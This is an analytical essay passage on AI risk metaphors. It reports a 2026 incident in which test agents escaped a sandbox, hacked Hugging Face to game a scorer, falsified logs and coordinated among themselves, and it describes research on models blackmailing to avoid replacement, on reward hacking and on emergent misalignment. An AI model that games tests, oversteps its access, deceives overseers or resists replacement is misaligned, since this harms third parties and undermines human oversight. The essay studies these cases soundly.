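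Perrow also uses the language of inevitability when he calls system accidents "normal", meaning that the possibility is built into certain systems, even if accidents are rare. He points out that hundreds of chemical plants have had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal for decades, but only one Bhopal has happened. He argues that society should abandon the most dangerous systems, scale them back, or redesign them with simpler connections and more slack. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft further apart. A listener who takes Malcolm literally has no reason to try any of these changes.

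### Whether they could and whether they should

In Spielberg's film, Malcolm complains that the scientists asked whether they could and not whether they should. This is probably the line people quote most often against new technology, and it treats the decision as a matter of individual scientists' consciences.

Suppose ten laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding, after careful thought, that it shouldn't. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰), so there is about a 65% chance that at least one builds it, even though every laboratory considered whether it should. Crichton's introduction to *Jurassic Park* puts the number of American biotechnology laboratories at more than two thousand. A rule that binds every laboratory would do more than asking each one to be thoughtful.

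The version of the speech in Crichton's novel does mention competition. Malcolm complains that scientists call it pointless to ask whether they should do something, because "if they don't do it, somebody else will". He treats this as an excuse, and sometimes it is, but it can also be true. In that case, a scientist who refuses avoids blame but doesn't prevent the work from being done.

The line also leaves out Hammond's power to decide. He recruited his chief geneticist, Henry Wu, by mocking universities for their forms and committees and offering him $10 million a year for five years with nobody to tell him how to spend it. Years later, Wu raises something like a "should" question when he proposes replacing the animals with slower, more docile ones that the staff could handle more easily. Hammond insists that the public wants real dinosaurs and shows him out. Muldoon thinks the staff should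 destroy the velociraptors, but he gets two rocket launchers only after threatening to resign and go to the press.

Andrew Maynard, who works on responsible innovation at Arizona State University, defends the film in his 2018 book *Films from the Future*, though he doesn't claim that it gets its science right or predicts the future. Responsible innovation means thinking about what a technology might do while people can still change it, and including those it will affect. Maynard values the film because it helps people without technical training join a conversation about new technology and tell experts what worries them. On this view, Malcolm's line can start a discussion, and questions about investors, competitors and laws can come up later.

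This is a good defence of showing the film to a class or a public meeting, but a weaker one of quoting the line in a speech, where it often ends the discussion. A good question also achieves little unless someone who can act on the answer is listening. Malcolm told Hammond before construction began that the park would fail, and Hammond built it anyway. During the visitors' tour, Hammond worries that Malcolm might panic the investors' lawyer, frighten the investors into withdrawing their money, or make trouble with the Costa Rican government, but not that he might persuade the scientists.

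## Did the AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 behave as the stories say?

In some ways they did. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI got out of a test, organised themselves in large numbers and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended. But outside investigators saw little sign that the agents meant to hurt anyone or to keep themselves running. Most of the agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was marked.

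### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which proves that it broke in. The instructions told agents to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But ExploitGym's designers estimate that the named flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag in 30–40% of the programs. They did not intend this, so many agents were unintentionally given tasks they could not pass without breaking the rules.

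METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what followed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the records of about 1,300 agent runs, mostly by having their own AI agents search them.

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of test agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for ideas there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

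The agents quickly learned to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI checked nothing else. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected a second check on how each of them had found its flag, so they spent the next few days trying to disguise their cheating. Some attacked Hugging Face to look for records that might show how the scorer worked.

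After one agent got into Hugging Face's system on 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. According to OpenAI, the agents took credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

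Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth case in September. These cases fit an escape story less well, because the company's own mistake may have let the models out. METR also cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of Ian Hogarth's taskforce, in which another company's agents improvised message boards during cyber tests.

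### Scoring the stories

The table compares the July attack with the stock version of *Frankenstein* and with *Jurassic Park*.

| Feature | The July attack | Stock *Frankenstein* | *Jurassic Park* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | Yes, but the models stayed on OpenAI's servers | Yes | Yes |
| Makers surprised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human negligence | Staff missed several warnings | The maker is proud and careless | Staff miss several warnings |
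| Concealment | Yes, mostly from the scorer | Little | By Nedry, not the animals |
| Coordination | About 1,200 agents | A single creature | Velociraptors hunt in packs |
| Motive | To pass a test | Revenge or power | Food, or money in Nedry's case |
| Malice | Little sign of it | Yes | None in the animals |
| Survival as a goal | Little sign of it | Often | The animals feed and breed |

*Jurassic Park* fits better, mainly because of what people at OpenAI did beforehand. On 8 May an agent in training tried to get onto the internet because its task referred to files it could not open. Within days other agents were leaving notes for one another, and around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service they used to exchange messages,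 and staff then discovered that somebody had taken over its administration. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for such incidents had not grasped the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence. The episode has much in common with the night in *Jurassic Park* when Hammond's engineers restart the park's computers without noticing that the main generators are off.

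Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. OpenAI and METR had agreed that the outside inquiry would not cover the company's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published text. Readers on the LessWrong forum, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to calling such an inquiry independent. METR had already answered part of this objection, stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. It also said it stood by those conclusions, although it had worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The restrictions make it unlikely that the published record exaggerates OpenAI's mistakes.

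The attack surprised OpenAI. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. A member of the investigating team was also surprised, and wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had thought OpenAI might have set up a test for groups of agents. The team instead found 1,200 separate agents that had made contact with each other on their own.

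The stories are less reliable about the boundary. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what was happening, which took about twelve days. The company was more like Norbert Wiener's operator, who has a working switch but doesn't know when to use it, than like the owner of an empty cage. OpenAI had not strictly lost control, but its ability to switch the agents off did not help Hugging Face during those twelve days.

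A fuller escape would need a model to run on computers that its developer does not control. Ortutay (2026) asked several researchers about this possibility for the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought that an agent might rent or hack outside hardware, after which nobody could unplug it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called this "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need huge data centres and few places could host them. His objection will weaken if capable models become cheaper to run. It also does not apply to attacks like the one in July, in which the model did not need to move to other computers.

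### What the agents were trying to do

These models write out working notes, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. METR used the notes to study why agents joined the attack. It had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and label the reasons that appeared, allowing more than one per agent.

| Reason in the agent's notes | Agents out of 100 |
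|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program that they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR concluded that most agents were trying to get the marking scheme. The software developer Simon Willison had summarised the incident on 22 July as a model breaking into Hugging Face to cheat "by stealing the answers", which was a fair reading of what OpenAI had disclosed by then.

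The numbers are rough. METR did the labelling with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and did not have time to check the labels closely. METR found that this model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. A chain of thought may also leave out part of what produced an action. Even so, METR would have had to misread the records badly to mistake a grievance against humanity for an interest in a scoring program.

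Fortune (2026) reported a similar impression from the victim's side. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it. One agent held back from a step that could have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, though it had found the stolen credentials itself.

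Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, though, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical, so they weren't acting innocently. One refused to join. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the records, METR found three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and none where an agent did so.

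The agents are closer to Dennis Nedry, the programmer in Jurassic Park, than to the velociraptors Jeffrey Ladish compared them to. Like the agents, Nedry knows he is breaking the rules and doesn't mean to hurt anyone, although he does it for money. Shelley's creature and the dinosaurs are less like the agents. The creature knows that murder is wrong but has a grievance, and a tyrannosaur has neither scruples nor a plan.

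Some agents hurt their own chances of passing by volunteering for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that other agents could learn how the scorer or the test software behaved. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed if it would "accept permadeath". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine fighting for its life, and METR's table of reasons does not include staying switched on.

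This is limited evidence against the comparison with HAL and Skynet. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag and so had little to lose. Ending a run also leaves the model intact, so an agent's response to the end of a run doesn't show how it would respond to a threat to the model itself. METR did not test whether the agents would have resisted an attempt to stop them. When Hugging Face cut off access, at least one agent mistook the error message for a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

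The evidence is most mixed on concealment. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed clear interest in tampering with the log of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. Their notes about tampering were always about fooling the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, the clearest being harmful changes that agents submitted to Hugging Face under innocent descriptions. Whom the agents meant to fool matters for judging their motives but less for safety, because a false log also misleads any person who reads it later.

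The agents cooperated more than either story would lead readers to expect. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others developed conventions for vetoes, deadlines and shared equipment. They sometimes quarrelled, but an agent that discovered something useful usually shared it without asking for anything in return. OpenAI had trained the research model behind about 95% of the activity to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the cooperation came partly from that training, although the company did not want it in this setting.

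### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Deven Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that only people can go rogue. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), he names the real difficulty after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game it has to win. Software with a fixed objective, he writes, will try every available way of reaching it unless someone specifies the limits. Wiener had worried about much the same kind of machine more than twenty years before the film. Desai thinks "rogue" is more harmful than ordinary anthropomorphism, because readers may conclude that the companies could have done nothing.

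Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said that OpenAI had rewarded them for communicating and that its sandboxes were extremely lax.

Both men are right that the agents never took up a cause of their own. The word "rogue" fits them quite well if it means someone who breaks his employer's rules, but not if it means someone who abandons his employer's goal for another, since almost everything the agents did was meant to get somebody a passing score. Desai's diagnosis overlooks the limit that ExploitGym's instructions did specify. The agents discussed it at length and treated it as an obstacle to a good score, which a clearer instruction might not have cured. Misra's "exactly" is too strong, because training can produce a habit that nobody wanted, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident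 and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, took a graver view in a brief published on 21 September. According to *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026), the panel found that agents with a seemingly benign task can set dangerous sub-goals, organise into hierarchies and try to hide their misbehaviour from researchers. A sub-goal is a step towards the main goal, such as getting into Hugging Face to pass a test. The panel considered the probability of losing control uncertain, but argued that the possible consequences are severe enough to justify far more attention and money.

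"Seemingly benign" is too mild a description of a hacking test with the usual safeguards turned off. The panel's point about hiding from researchers also goes further than METR's findings, which mostly concern the scorer. Its claims about sub-goals and hierarchies are better supported, because METR documented both in detail.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. The panel could accept most of Desai's account of the mechanism, because a system with a fixed objective sets sub-goals when it can't reach that objective directly. The two sides disagree about how much the behaviour depends on the circumstances. If a badly made test and a weak sandbox were the main causes, a company can prevent the behaviour by fixing both, but if the model has the same tendency in new situations, fixing one test will only postpone the next incident.

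### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An experiment could do much to settle this. A developer could give one group of agents solvable tasks and another group impossible ones, tell half of each group to stay off outside systems, and compare how often agents try to break out under each of the four conditions. If only agents with impossible tasks and no explicit ban try to, the fault lies mainly in the set-up. If agents also try when the task is solvable or when breaking out is forbidden, the panel's reading is much better supported.

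The existing record gives a few partial answers. The agents that tried to cheat in July usually had impossible tasks, as did the agents that caused the first trouble in May, which supports Desai and Misra. But one of the May agents was filling in a spreadsheet and another was looking for a protein database, so the behaviour didn't depend on a test that told agents to hack.

On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using to exchange messages, which wiped the old message board. Agents built a new one by a different method within two days. OpenAI notes that the research model was in training while the earlier message boards and internet access existed. This suggests that the model had learned to look for such channels and continued to do so after one was removed.

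Agents that risked their own tasks to help others are a problem for the simplest version of the *WarGames* argument, because a program that pursues only its assigned objective should not give it up for another agent's. Misra could answer that, if training rewarded cooperation, the agents were still doing what training had taught them. One researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations, but METR could not investigate whether this explained the attack.

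Training records could help to settle that. Researchers could find when agents began leaving notes for one another, check whether those attempts earned higher rewards, and see whether the habit fades in a model trained without those attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders help trace the "motives" behind the worst of them back to training. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded such tracing, as well as the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

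METR could not run experiments on the main model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers no longer had access to it.

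## Can stories about rogue AI make AI systems behave worse?

Stories about rogue AI probably can make AI systems behave worse to some extent, although nobody has measured the effect of novels and films on their own. Researchers have shown that changing what a small language model reads about AI changes the choices it makes. Anthropic also suspects that science fiction helps explain why its models used blackmail in a 2025 test. But the training a company adds later seems to matter more than the stories.

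A language model first learns to continue text, a stage called "pretraining", and later learns to follow instructions and behave well, a stage called "post-training". The pretraining text includes a century of stories about robot rebellions, along with reviews, plot summaries and arguments about them. To predict the next line of such a story well, a model has to learn how robots in stories usually behave. Developers then give the model the role of "an AI assistant". If a user's documents suggest that someone plans to switch the assistant off, the most likely continuation, based on the stories, may be resistance. Shelley's creature learned about himself in a similar way when he read *Paradise Lost* and compared himself to Satan.

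Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, drew attention to this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). His main example was a blog post, not a novel. The post argued that powerful AI will probably have bad goals, and Turner suggested that a model that learns to predict such posts may become more likely to adopt bad goals. He proposed measuring the effect in existing models, then trying remedies on a small scale, then asking a large company to apply them.

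Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thought the mechanism was likely real. He had noticed that AI systems often misbehave in ways that people on internet forums had predicted. Those people may simply have been right, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, but the predictions may also have helped cause the misbehaviour.

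Transformer describes an experiment that shows how this could happen. Researchers trained a model on statements that Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Anthropic found during the training of Claude 4 that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Anthropic had published the transcripts from that research, and they were probably in the model's training data.

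### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of this question. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion word fragments. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents, written by other AI systems for the study, which showed AI behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included imitation research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

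The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action. The last column gives the result after post-training, when the researchers also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

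| Reading | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad actions by only six points, and not at all in scenarios the documents did not cover. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. But when they added the bad examples only at the very end of pretraining, the model picked the bad action over 70% of the time,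 and still did so 43% of the time after post-training.

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% after training on ordinary web text may partly reflect random guessing by a small model. Guessing can't explain the 9%. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, which suggests that such discussion in ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed news and research along with the fiction, so the result doesn't show how much the robot stories contributed.

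Tice and colleagues tested fiction, but only stories about virtuous AI. They added kind AI characters to out-of-copyright books, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked far less well than documents that directly described AI making difficult choices. Much of the text in fiction is about scenery and other characters, and the direct documents were more like the test. Stories about murderous AI may also have little effect on a small model, but nobody has tested this.

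The researchers trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive, and the test was a single choice between two options. Their models were also far smaller than the ones companies sell and could not work as agents.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 more capable models. It gave each one access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die.

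Anthropic called the version with the emergency alert "extremely contrived", and its researchers said they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm. A real agent could usually ask somebody or raise an objection, so we can't infer from the rates how often agents would blackmail people at work. The contrived setup may also help explain the blackmail, because a machine that reads private messages, learns of a plan to shut it down and finds a secret it can use is in a situation much like HAL's.

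Anthropic published its own explanation the following May, in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had considered whether rewards in post-training accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were conversations in which the model used no tools, whereas in the blackmail test it acted as an agent. The researchers argue that the model, with little relevant training, treated the emails as the start of "a dramatic story" and continued it based on its pretraining. They think it "most likely" learned how to expect an AI to behave from science fiction.

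They offer several kinds of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character called Claude. Further post-training with rewards made a model behave better, which counts against the idea that the rewards had caused the problem. Training a model on invented stories about a well-behaved AI made it less likely to misbehave, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on such stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

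But the success of a remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a comparable model without science fiction to see whether it would also blackmail people. Other remedies worked without any stories. One, a set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, cut misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to almost nothing.

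The effect of the name also has more than one explanation. A science fiction writer commenting on the Transformer article argued that machines misbehave in fiction and in reality for the same reason, because avoiding shutdown helps them reach almost any goal. One model in Anthropic's test, which had the goal of serving American interests, reasoned that it could not do so after being switched off. If blackmail came only from that calculation, the AI's name shouldn't matter. But the name may bring with it values that restrain the calculation, in which case a model under another name would behave worse even if it had never read about HAL.

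*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. The result is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios. Later models may have recognised the test, which many people had written about by then. In a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog, researchers simulated other kinds of work and still found agents altering records and hiding code changes.

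### A villain from bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can start behaving like a villain without reading any new stories about one. They gave a model further training on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and never warned the user. The model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave people, in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which discusses the experiment, puts the rate of such behaviour at about 20%.

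Betley and colleagues ran another version in which the user asked for the insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not become malicious. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned something about what kind of assistant it was. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users is probably malicious in other ways, while one that helps a teacher is not. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, holds roughly this view, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. He thinks models infer a whole character by combining small clues with what they learned in pretraining.

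The model must have learned what malicious characters are like from its pretraining text, but those characters could be human, since the text is full of fraudsters, hackers and murderers. Betley's experiment does not show that Skynet had any special influence.

Removing stories about rogue AI from the training text might not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on the same insecure code, then had it write number sequences. They deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

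### How much later training can undo

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, has a stake in this argument because its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI system that deceives its makers. Some readers objected that such writing might make the story come true. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, and even seems to have Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most writers on the internet don't share.

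The group also cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained copies of Claude on false documents. Some documents said that Claude constantly engages in reward hacking, and others said that it never does. Copies trained on the first kind cheated more on a difficult task, but post-training on behaviour greatly reduced the cheating.

The blackmail results weaken the group's example, because Claude Opus 4 was one of the Claude 4 models it described as well behaved. A model can behave well in ordinary conversation and return to patterns it learned earlier in a situation its safety training did not cover. But the success of Anthropic's remedies supports the group's main point that developers can override much of what a model has read.

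Rewards and the text a model reads may also combine to cause misbehaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found emergent misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking during realistic training. Ordinary safety training made these models behave in chat but not when they worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between reward hacking and being bad. Apparently, the models learned to cheat from the rewards and learned from their reading what cheating implied about them.

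This could be relevant to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although nobody has traced their behaviour to particular text. The agents' focus on the scorer looks more like a result of rewards than of robot stories. Evans also thinks reward hacking may not fit his account of models taking on characters.

### What writers and developers could do

An author who stopped writing about robot rebellions would change the behavior of AI systems very little. A 100,000-word novel contains about 130,000 word fragments, and the extra documents that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining were as long as about 38,000 such novels. A famous story has more influence than its length alone would suggest, because people quote and discuss it widely, but no author can withdraw the discussion that already exists.

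Developers can leave stories about malicious AI out of the training data, or label them as bad examples so that the model learns to recognise such behaviour without imitating it. They can also add good examples, which Tice and colleagues found worked better than removal, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four points. The best examples often showed an AI considering the harmful action, explaining why it was wrong and rejecting it. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that examples with reasons worked better than examples of good conduct alone. A novelist who wanted to help would therefore do better to write about a machine that considers doing harm and decides against it than about one that never considers it.

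AI researchers may have more reason for restraint than novelists, because a research report can name a particular model and explain how its developers watch for deception. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that developers should filter discussions of security measures out of training text, so that a misaligned model would have to work out for itself how to get round them and might make mistakes that expose it. A company can leave research reports out of its training text and still publish them, so that other researchers can check them.

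In May 2026, the Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* presented Anthropic's explanation as an accusation against fiction. Critics could fairly object that the explanation moves the blame from developers to writers, who did not build the model, choose its training text or give it access to anyone's email. The Next Web (2026) added that an AI playing the part of an evil AI does as much damage as an evil one.

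The headline was a little unfair to Kutasov and colleagues, who mainly faulted the gap in Anthropic's own safety training. Their results still support the objection, because training on conversations about ethical dilemmas, totalling a few million word fragments, almost eliminated the behaviour. Anthropic could probably have prevented most of it before release without any change to the stories.

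## Should the comparisons be kept, repaired or replaced?

Developers can filter what a model reads, but people will go on comparing AI to things they already know. Some critics would drop the comparisons, some would retell the old stories more faithfully, and some would keep the comparisons but check what each one leaves out. The last approach is the most practical, because people who reject comparisons tend to end up using them, and every alternative to *Frankenstein* and *Jurassic Park* leaves something out too.

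### The case for dropping them

People often offer a comparison instead of an argument. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of AI, once repeated on a podcast a comparison between training an AI system and raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub. The animal may be charming, but however well you raise it, it could tear your face off when it grows up. Critics ask why anyone should think of a chimpanzee rather than a puppy. The chimpanzee comparison shows that early good behaviour doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, but not how likely an AI system is to turn on people.

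A speaker who uses animals as evidence of likelihood would have to count all the similar cases. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 kinds of large plant-eating wild mammals, of which people had domesticated 14, or about 9%. If the speaker counted litters of puppies instead, the success rate would be close to 100%. Neither figure helps until somebody uses the way developers train a language model to show which group it belongs to. Once a speaker has done that, the animal comparison adds little except vividness.

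A defender of the comparisons can reply that nobody can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet, so people have to reason from something else. Even a forecaster who extends a line on a graph assumes that the future will resemble the past.

In January 2026, The Conversation (2026) published a broader complaint about misleading metaphors. The writer blames them on the belief in "autonomous technology" that Langdon Winner described, and lists *Frankenstein* among the stories that express it. The writer advises against making AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, and recommends verbs such as "calculate" over "imagine". The writer also suggests replacing the term "AI" with "complex information processing", a name researchers considered in the field's early days.

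The advice has mixed results when applied to the attack on Hugging Face. "AI agents broke into Hugging Face" might become "OpenAI ran programs that calculated a way into Hugging Face's computers". The new sentence is better because it names the company, but it also sounds as though OpenAI intended the attack, since people usually decide what their tools are for. The article calls stories about machines rebelling or acting inexplicably "(always) fabricated". The July agents did not rebel, but METR could not explain why many of them stopped at the same moment.

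An argument in August showed how hard comparisons are to avoid. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a very popular account of the attack, in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted an objection by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth argued that such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing, misleads them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Agents cannot die, he wrote, because they were never alive. But he then made a comparison of his own, writing that agents do what their code tells them, "just as water finds its way down a slope". His complaint about sandboxing doesn't depend on this comparison, which leaves out that the agents read the description of a test and then disguised their route, and that no programmer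 wrote their behaviour into their code.

Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus also quotes, came closer to a literal description. He wrote that OpenAI had let thousands of programs write to a shared folder, and that the "civilizations" were text files. His description is a useful correction, but it leaves out the files' contents, which included assignments, deadlines and vetoes.

### The case for retelling the stories

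The French sociologist Bruno Latour defended *Frankenstein* in his essay "Love Your Monsters" (2011). He was writing about environmental policy, and objected to the idea that humanity should respond to pollution by withdrawing from technology. Latour thought Victor repents of the wrong crime, because blaming himself for his ambition conceals that he abandoned the creature. He concluded that people should look after their technologies as they do their children, and stay involved when something goes wrong. Some literary scholars also side with the creature. Elisabeth Bronfen told Swissinfo that he speaks poetically, while Victor sounds like a fanatic indifferent to the people around him.

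Latour's reading of the novel, like Winner's, implies that companies have duties after they release a model. But a company should sometimes get rid of a model, which a parent must not do with a difficult child. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved in the July attack. By Latour's analogy with parenthood, this looks a little like abandonment, though most people would call it responsible.

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, suggests a different repair. She argues that fictional machines are human-like because drama requires it, and that viewers should read them as metaphors for social questions, not as forecasts. Karel Čapek's robots, for example, are useful for discussing how employers treat workers. Her approach suits a classroom or a film review, but it is less useful to a senator who wants to know whether AI agents can get out of a sandbox.

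Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed scholars about what is missing from stories about AI. In "Expert views about missing AI narratives" (2022), they report that the familiar stories swing between threat and easy technical solutions, and leave out the everyday reality of AI. They want more varied storytellers, and they want people to ask what the public would like from AI. An obvious candidate for a missing story is that of a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects for reasons she never learns. That story is hard to tell because she may not know that a program was involved.

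Pictures may be easier to change than plots. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers free illustrations that avoid humanoid robots and glowing brains, and a Greek journalism site used one when it reprinted the article from The Conversation. These pictures are more accurate, but they may not change many opinions. In the American experiment on images of AI, pictures alone had no measurable effect on support for the technology.

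### The case for keeping them, with care

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas takes a more tolerant view. In *AI is Like…* (2023), he collected 55 comparisons that people make with AI, noted what each one draws policymakers' attention to, and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | One of the comparisons | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Lost understanding and accountability |
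| How it works | Evolutionary process | Surprising results and reward hacking |
| How people relate to it | Animal | Who is liable for harm |
| What people use it for | Weapon | The laws of war, and the spread to other countries |
| Its side effects | Pollutant | The quality of information online |

Maas has no separate entry for *Frankenstein* or *Jurassic Park*, but both overlap with several others. The stock Frankenstein monster is close to the "supernatural entity", a force beyond human understanding or control. Shelley's novel is closer to "our creation", which brings in the duties of a parent. The dinosaurs could count as animals, or as part of a "complex adaptive system", where Maas mentions Perrow's "normal accidents". A reference to the dinosaurs may therefore lead one listener to think about liability and another about engineering.

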